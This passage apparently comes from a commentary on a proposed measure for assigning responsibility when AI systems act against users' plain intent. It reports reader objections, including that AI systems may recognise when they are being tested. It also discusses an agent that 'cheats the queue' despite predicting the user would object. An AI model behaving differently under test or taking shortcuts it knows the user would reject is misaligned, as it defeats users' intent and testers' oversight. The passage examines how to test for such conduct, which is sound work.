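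Schneier and Raghavan hope that the measure will help assign responsibility. Users would answer for the plain intent of their requests, and it would count as the AI's misbehaviour if the system went against that intent. One reader objected that a person who chooses an unreliable tool should answer for the result, just as a builder who uses substandard steel can't excuse a collapse by saying the bridge was meant to stand. Another doubted that testers could try enough cases, and expected AI systems to recognise when they were being tested. A third cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to doubt that testers can isolate such tests from the real world.

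An agent that cheats the queue may have misjudged what the user would accept, or it may have predicted an objection and gone ahead. These two explanations also don't correspond to the two kinds of genie, and the coefficient would be the same for both. The first problem requires a better user model, and the second requires a change in what controls the agent's actions. Testers could find out more by asking the model, in a separate session, how the user would react to each shortcut, and comparing its answers with what the agent did.
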